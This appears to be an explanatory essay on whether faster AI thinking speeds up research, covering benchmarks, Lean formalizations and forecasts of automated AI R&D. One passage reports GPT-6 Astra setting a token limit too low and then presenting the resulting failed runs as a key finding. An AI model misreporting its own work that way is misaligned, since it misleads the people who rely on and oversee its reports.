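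On some tasks, longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed. However, more reasoning helped on the difficult exam questions mentioned earlier.

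Running many chains is another way to use extra computation. On ARC puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. If each puzzle counts as an opponent in the Elo formula, o3 gained about 140 points from 7.4 doublings of the number of samples, or 19 per doubling. Strangmüller's smallest gain was 51 per doubling. The two figures measure different things, but repeated sampling seems to have been a fairly weak way for o3 to use more computation.

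A chess engine can work out exactly which positions can follow from a move, so a deeper search can expose an error in its first judgement. Most reasoning models lack this advantage. A language model usually checks its reasoning with the same network that produced it, and an early mistake stays in the text it reads at every later step. Extra time should help more when something outside the model can catch mistakes, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program.

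### Insight and incubation

Progress on a hard problem can be sudden. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) repeatedly asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems, but on problems that needed an insight they stayed low until shortly before people found the answer.

Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding the key idea in each hour of thought. The chance of finding it within *t* hours is

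*1 − 0.9^t*

which is 10% after one hour, 65% after ten and almost 100% after 100. If half of all problems need an idea that this researcher would never have, the figures become 5%, 33% and 50%, and no speed-up can raise them above 50%. In this simple model, ten researchers working for an hour also do as well as one working for ten hours, provided they don't all try the same ideas. Serial speed is then useful mainly for working out the consequences once somebody has the idea.

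Taking a break from a problem can help too, an effect psychologists call incubation. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found that people did better on average after setting a problem aside. One explanation is that a break helps them forget a wrong approach. A language model can do that at once by starting a new chain of thought without the old text. Another explanation is that people come across useful hints during the break, such as a colleague's remark or an unexpected lab result, and thinking faster does not make those hints arrive sooner.

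On some problems, more thinking time cannot make up for a lack of ability. A chess program that searches every possible line would eventually play perfectly, however crude its judgement, because the game is finite. Researchers have no complete list of moves to search, and Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insights, however fast it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve most of the HorizonMath problems, even though it wrote more on those than on the ones it solved. At least some of them probably required an idea that a longer chain of reasoning would not have produced.

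## How long AI systems take over whole research tasks

The fairest measure of research speed is the elapsed time from setting a task to getting an acceptable result. An AI system spends only part of that time thinking. It also reads files and search results, and waits for programs, experiments and people. In one test with professional tasks, a service that writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard one finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast. In 2026, AI systems completed three large mathematical proofs in 3 to 24 days each, with dozens of agents working in parallel on at least two of them.

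### Thinking, reading and waiting

Suppose a programming agent writes 40,000 tokens, reads 500,000 tokens of code and test results, and waits four minutes for tests to run. Assume it reads 7,000 tokens per second, as Huang's server did, and writes at either of OpenAI's two speeds for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Part of the task | Seconds at 54 tokens per second | Seconds at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
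| Thinking and writing | 741 | 53 |
| Reading | 71 | 71 |
| Waiting for tests | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 1,052 | 365 |

In the second case, the agent generates tokens 14 times as fast but finishes the task only 2.9 times as fast. Thinking falls from 70% of the total time to 15%, so doubling the token rate from there would save only 27 seconds.

Amdahl's law, which limits what extra processors can achieve, also applies to faster thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

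*speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

If thinking takes up 70% of the time a task requires and becomes 14 times as fast, the whole task becomes 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05), or about 2.9, times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the task only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast.

The law assumes that everything else takes as long as before, which isn't always true when a person is involved. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), used to wait a couple of minutes for a task to finish, and now gets the result before there is time to switch to other work. Suppose someone starts a two-minute task, switches to other work and returns after 12 minutes. If the task takes nine seconds instead, the person is still there when it ends, and the delay is 80 times shorter.

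Experiments are harder to speed up than reasoning. At 14 times the speed, an agent would finish eight hours of reasoning in 34 minutes, but eight hours of model training would still take eight hours. OpenAI's hope of fitting several rounds into one working day is therefore realistic only for experiments that run quickly.

### Timed comparisons

The cleanest way to test the effect of token rate alone is to run the same model on slower and faster hardware. Cerebras did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of tasks from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work that includes legal, financial and engineering documents. The fast version completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast, at matched quality. If it ran throughout at its top speed of 14 times the standard token rate, Amdahl's law implies that thinking took up about 88% of the original time, and that no increase in token rate could make these tasks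 more than 8.7 times as fast. If its average speed was lower, thinking took up a larger share of the original time.

Cerebras also compared two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore finished seven times as fast, although Cerebras says it writes 11 times as fast as Fable 5. The two figures could differ because the models wrote different numbers of tokens or spent time on things other than writing.

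This result deserves some caution because Cerebras sells the faster hardware and ran each model in a different agent program (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code). The 78 hours for Fable 5 are probably a sum over questions that partly ran at the same time, since Cerebras dates the run to July 13–15 and three days contain only 72 hours. In that case, the average question took GPT-5.6 Sol 16 seconds and Fable 5 nearly two minutes. Cerebras does not report how long humans take, and answering exam questions is only a small part of research.

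A new model can also finish sooner by working more efficiently. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, OpenAI estimates about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also scored higher, at 72.6% compared with 65.7%. The times are based on simulated delays, so they are less certain than measured times.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is the best-known comparison of AI agents with people at research engineering. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

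The agents reached a modest score much sooner than people did, but they gained less from additional hours and never reached the highest scores, so these results don't give a single speed ratio. The models in that test are now two years old. METR's time-horizon timings cover more tasks and newer models, and they show agents working several times faster than people on the tasks the agents completed.

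### Three proofs

Mathematical tasks are well suited to timing because a computer can check whether they are finished. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Formalization, the conversion of an existing proof into such a language, takes people a long time because they have to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in.

In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. They took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens. The only human input was occasional instructions about priorities. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician had a five-year grant for the same job, which is about 166 times as long as the agents took.

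Most of that ratio could come from the number of agents. A single chain of thought at 50 tokens per second would need 3.8 years to write six billion tokens. The agents wrote them in 11 days, averaging about 6,300 tokens per second between them, which is equal to the output of about 126 such chains running without a break.

Dividing the work this way requires knowing in advance which lemmas the proof needs. The agents weren't looking for a new proof, so they could take most of the lemmas from the published literature. Anthropic's first attempts failed when agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. It succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, so one agent can use a theorem while another is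 still proving it. The agents also checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, their shared plan on the fifth day still allowed one to three weeks to finish a major step, a theorem of Barry Mazur's. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. The night before, they had estimated that another step, Ribet's level lowering, would take months, but the whole proof was complete within a week. Models may learn to make such estimates from human writing about human projects, in which case the estimates roughly indicate how long people expect this work to take.

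The 166-fold ratio also compares different products. Most of the Lean code is machine-written and not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The agents reused 106 files from the human project and a related one. Excluding generated boilerplate, about 7% of the final proof came from the failed attempts. The grant's length is also planned rather than measured.

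A smaller project is better evidence of what a few agents can do. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to have agents formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which concerns writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The work took three days.

In October, the company Axiom Math completed an even larger formalization, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

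People were more heavily involved in this project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If all 31 had worked on it every day for the 24 days, they would have put in 744 days of labour. The agents also started from a blueprint, and the 24 days may not include the time it took to prepare. But some of the work went beyond translation, because the team had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, the most serious of which required a different route to one of the main theorems.

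A fair comparison would use the time a human team needs to formalize the same 15,000 pages. The 100 mathematicians who worked on the proof for decades were discovering it, so their time is not comparable.

The third case produced new mathematics. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage in how much data they need to read to answer yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and the system later improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson confirmed that an AI had solved the problem and recalled a 2019 attempt that turned out to be wrong.

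The 17 years between the conjecture and its proof are about 2,000 times as long as three days, but this ratio doesn't measure thinking speed. Nobody worked on the problem full time for 17 years, and the proof uses ideas that Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang published only in 2023.

The three-day duration limits the length of the longest chain of reasoning behind the proof. At 50 tokens per second, a model could write 13 million tokens in that time, equivalent to 54 working days of human thought under Epoch AI's assumption. The actual chain was probably much shorter, because PSI used several instances of the model, which may have worked in parallel, and some of the time must have gone into checking.

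People took longer to understand the proof than it took to produce. When PSI announced the result, four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August were still writing a shorter explanation for experts. Mathematicians can rely on Lean to know that the theorem is true, but to build on its ideas they have to wait for others to make sense of them or do that work alone.

All three durations come from projects that succeeded, so they leave out the days that other runs spent on problems they didn't solve.

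### Results below the required standard

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean, so people have to decide whether a result is good enough. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

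A fast result can create more work later if it contains a mistake. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would have misled readers who trusted it, and correcting the mistake would have required repeating the experiment.

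The next month's models did better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A system that drafts a plan in minutes has time to try again, so these models left much of their speed advantage unused. More attempts might not have helped, however, because the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

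A result below the standard has no speed-up of its own, because effective speed-up compares times for work of the same quality. If a person repairs the result, the repair counts too:

*effective speed-up = human time ÷ (AI time + time to check and repair)*

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and an AI system drafts it in 30 minutes but leaves four hours of checking and repairs. The speed-up is 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. A system that thinks 14 times as fast could cut the drafting time to about two minutes, which would raise the speed-up only to about 2.0. Halving the time spent on checking and repairs instead would raise it to 3.2. If checking and repairs took more than seven and a half hours, the person would finish sooner without the AI.

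Once a model meets the standard, people can stop repairing its work, so repair time no longer reduces the time the model saves. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

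## The thinking speeds assumed in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research mostly assume that each system thinks between 5 and 100 times as fast as a person. By 2026 leading models generated tokens fast enough to match most of these speeds, but they did not complete whole research tasks that fast. The forecasts also use different estimates of how fast people think, so OpenAI's standard service for GPT-5.6 Sol runs at six times human speed by one forecaster's definition and 32 times by another's.

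### Where the assumed speeds come from

Jacob Steinhardt's GPT-2030 essay starts from token rates measured in April 2023. By that measure, GPT-4 matched the speed of human thought, at about 500 tokens per minute, and the smaller GPT-3.5 was about three times as fast. Steinhardt was unsure whether larger models would slow systems down more than better hardware would speed them up. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with even odds of a figure between 0.5 and 20 times. He chose five partly because he expected speed gains beyond roughly that point to bring diminishing practical benefits.

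Steinhardt added that an operator could run fewer copies at a higher speed. He estimated that one copy running *k*² times as fast can replace *k*³ ordinary copies. If *k* is 5 and ordinary copies run at five times human speed, the operator replaces 125 of them with a single copy running at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth.

In "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same trade-off but assumed that humans think much more slowly, at 100 tokens per minute. By that measure, GPT-4 was about five times as fast as a person, whereas Steinhardt had estimated that they were equally fast. From GPT-4 Turbo's price and the number of chips he expected by 2027, Aschenbrenner estimated that the world's hardware could do the thinking of 100 million human researchers, with half the chips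 left for experiments. He used Steinhardt's trade-off to convert this into about a million researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

The figure of one million copies seems too high. If each copy already runs at five times human speed, 20 million copies do the work of 100 million people, and trading copies for speed would leave 160,000 running at 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers matter little to his argument. He also expected automated researchers to find ways to run another 10 or 100 times faster, because a year after the original GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash matched it on reasoning benchmarks while running about ten times as fast.

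Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumed 10 to 100 times human speed in the essay Machines of Loving Grace. He based this range on how quickly 2024 models could read and write a page of text, so it compares reading and writing speeds rather than thinking speeds. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a leading company whose AI workforce in March 2027 equals 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times human speed. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a stronger model that thinks about 50 times as fast as people.

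| Forecast | Published | Times human speed | How the forecaster arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2023 | 5 by 2030, or 125 with fewer copies | Measured token rates, then judgement |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 5, soon 10 to 100 | GPT-4's token rate, then Steinhardt's trade-off |
| Amodei | 2024 | 10 to 100 | Time models took to read and write a page |
| Forethought's interviews | March 2025 | 30 | Stipulated for a thought experiment |
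| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 30, then 50 | Scenario, supported by a forecast of computing power |

Other models start from the amount of AI labour. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff measures it by the computing power available to run AI systems. The research organisation Forethought, in a report on whether automation would cause a "software intelligence explosion", argues that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Either approach can predict very fast progress without specifying how fast any single system thinks.

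### Which of these speeds exist already

The number of tokens per second that a forecast requires depends on how fast it assumes humans think. The table converts the forecasts' assumed speeds into tokens per second using Aschenbrenner's and Steinhardt's rates for human thinking.

| Times human speed | If people think 100 tokens per minute | If people think 380 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 42 |
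| 30 | 50 | 253 |
| 50 | 83 | 422 |
| 100 | 167 | 844 |
| 125 | 208 | 1,056 |

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 had come true by 2026, when the standard services for leading models ran at 40 to 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs at up to 750 tokens per second, which is 450 times human speed by Aschenbrenner's definition and about 90 times by Steinhardt's. Both figures exceed AI 2027's 50 times. Trillion-parameter models running at around 1,000 tokens per second exceed 100 times human speed by both definitions.

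These comparisons assume that a model needs no more tokens than a person. At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5 would take 2.2 to 22 minutes to write the number of tokens Epoch AI estimated for a software task that takes a person an hour, so it would be 2.7 to 27 times as fast as the person. Even the higher speed is below the 30 times in AI 2027 and Forethought's interviews, although newer models may need fewer tokens.

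The ratios are much higher in mathematics. At the same speed, GPT-5 would finish an average olympiad-level problem in 23 seconds, and contestants get 230 times as long. But in METR's timings of a wider range of work, agents were only several times faster than people, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on Epoch AI's own research tasks.

### Speed, copies and compute

Many copies of a researcher can't replace one very fast researcher if the copies duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. A simple way to model this is

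*research labour = speed × copies^λ*

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the work divides perfectly, and only the product of speed and copies matters. If λ is 0.5, four times as many copies do only twice as much useful research. Speed has no such penalty in this formula because one researcher working 30 times as fast gets 30 years of consecutive work done in a year, and can use each result before starting the next step.

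The table shows three ways to provide 900 times one person's thinking.

| Copies | Speed | Labour if λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 117 | 30 | 8 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 324 | 164 | 83 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

At λ = 0.5, 30 copies at 30 times human speed do more than five times as much research as 900 copies at human speed. How a company divides its computing power between speed and copies can therefore matter more than how much it has.

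The right value of λ surely depends on the work. It was probably high for the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the agents knew most of the lemmas in advance. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to cooperate better than people because they can share context and may be able to read each other's internal states. Better cooperation would raise λ and make speed less important.

The formula also shows when it pays to run fewer, faster copies. Under Steinhardt's trade-off, speed rises by *k*² while the number of copies falls by *k*³, so labour changes by a factor of

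*k² ÷ k^(3λ) = k^(2 − 3λ)*

This is an increase if λ is below two-thirds. With *k* = 5 and λ = 0.5, the faster copies do 2.2 times as much research, although they produce a fifth as many total tokens.

On actual hardware, the tradeoff between speed and number of copies can be much worse. In the configuration SemiAnalysis described, a tenfold increase in each user's speed cut the number of copies per chip by a factor of about 300, from 236 to less than one. With λ = 0.5, the slow copies would do about 1.7 times as much research as the fast ones. The fast copies would do more only if λ were below about 0.4. A laboratory with this hardware might sensibly run most of its agents slowly and reserve high speeds for work that must be done in sequence.

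AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, cites a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

If compute for experiments stays the same, 164 times as much labour makes progress 16.5 times as fast, while the 30-fold increase from 900 copies at human speed makes it 6.5 times as fast. These estimates are only illustrative, because they combine two formulas that may measure labour differently.

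Aschenbrenner predicted a much smaller speedup than Greenblatt's formula implies. He expected a million-fold increase in research effort to make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast, and considered that estimate conservative. In a formula like Greenblatt's, this implies an exponent on labour of one-sixth. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the same increase in effort would make progress 2,000 times as fast.

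AI 2027 also assumes that adding labour speeds up research much less than proportionally. In its scenario, an AI workforce equal to 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed speeds up algorithmic progress only about fourfold. Forecasters who assume similar thinking speeds can therefore disagree widely about the pace of research.

### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff, and that each copy had the same skills as the original but thought 30 times as fast. The company had extra computing power to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training grew only at the usual rate.

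The researchers estimated how much sooner they would have finished one of their past projects and how long the company would need to make several years' worth of normal progress.

| Researcher | Past project | Normal progress and time needed | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
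| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes the range as 2 to 20 times. Even the highest estimate is far below the 900-fold increase in thinking, and most are below the 16.5 times that the combined formulas give. These researchers either gave labour less weight relative to compute than Greenblatt does, or doubted that the copies would divide the work well. One said that adding engineers can slow a project, for example because they have to review each other's code.

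Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more people to think of new ones would not help much. The researchers disagreed most about how far better thinking could make up for this constraint. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go ranged from 5% to five times if they had no bugs, and from 5% to ten times if they were run at a smaller scale whenever possible.

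Small experiments use little compute, and the time needed to write the code often limits how many a team can run, so fast AI programmers would help a lot. But the results don't always carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on small models could have dropped it.

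Every researcher considered the same combination of 30 copies and 30 times the speed, so the interviews can't show how much of the expected gain came from speed. A second question about 900 copies at human speed would have tested the labour formula directly. Forethought also found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Two of the five thought better allocation of people and computers would make little difference, while another expected it to speed up whole projects 10 to 100 times, so an average of the five answers would mean little.

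### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

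The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

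METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, but AI researchers need not have thought twice as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, progress at 1.9 times the old rate requires 3.2 times as much labour. That labour could come from researchers who work 3.2 times as fast or, at λ = 0.5, from about ten times as many researchers working at the old speed. Better models could have the same effect without a change in the researchers' speed or number.

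The likelier explanations are that the models could do more of the work and that Anthropic ran more of them. Faster thinking was probably not the main cause, since public token rates at standard speeds barely changed between 2024 and 2026, although the speeds Anthropic uses for its own research are not public.

Tadepalli argues that compute explains more of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, in Greenblatt's formula, doubling R&D compute would by itself make progress 1.37 times as fast, and labour would then have to grow only 1.8-fold for progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute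 does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns a different quantity, the compute that researchers use to test ideas.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

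Still, the result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He puts the measured pace several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. That pace supports the scenario's forecast of overall progress more than its assumption that AI researchers will think 30 or 50 times as fast as people.

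### The case for higher and lower assumptions

Aschenbrenner's main argument for high speeds is that automated researchers will work on making themselves faster. Taalas's chip and Gwern's list of possible changes show that hardware allows for such speedups. A laboratory may also pay far more for speed than ordinary customers would, especially if its work is hard to divide among copies.

Gains in token efficiency would add to this, and forecasts that assume a token rate and stop there leave them out.

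Erdil's trade-off between speed and quality is a reason to expect lower speeds. Developers could use better hardware to run a deeper model at the same speed as before, which is roughly what happened with standard services between 2024 and 2026. Companies might also hand research over to AI while each token is still worth much less than a moment of a human expert's thought, if enough copies working together were useful. The first automated researchers could then be slow to finish any one task.

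Faster thinking also helps less when researchers have to wait for experiments, as Amdahl's law implies. Aschenbrenner attributes the strongest version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics worked on other subjects and didn't know what the laboratories had already learned, so they are a poor guide to what automated researchers inside a laboratory could do.

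An automated researcher working at 100 times human speed would have 800 hours to think during an eight-hour training run, equal to 20 working weeks for a person. Aschenbrenner expects such researchers to spend that time checking code and choosing better experiments, and reports that colleagues at AI laboratories thought this could cut compute use by a factor of three to ten on most projects. Forethought's first interviewee expected bug-free code to speed up experiments by 30% and better design to add 15%.
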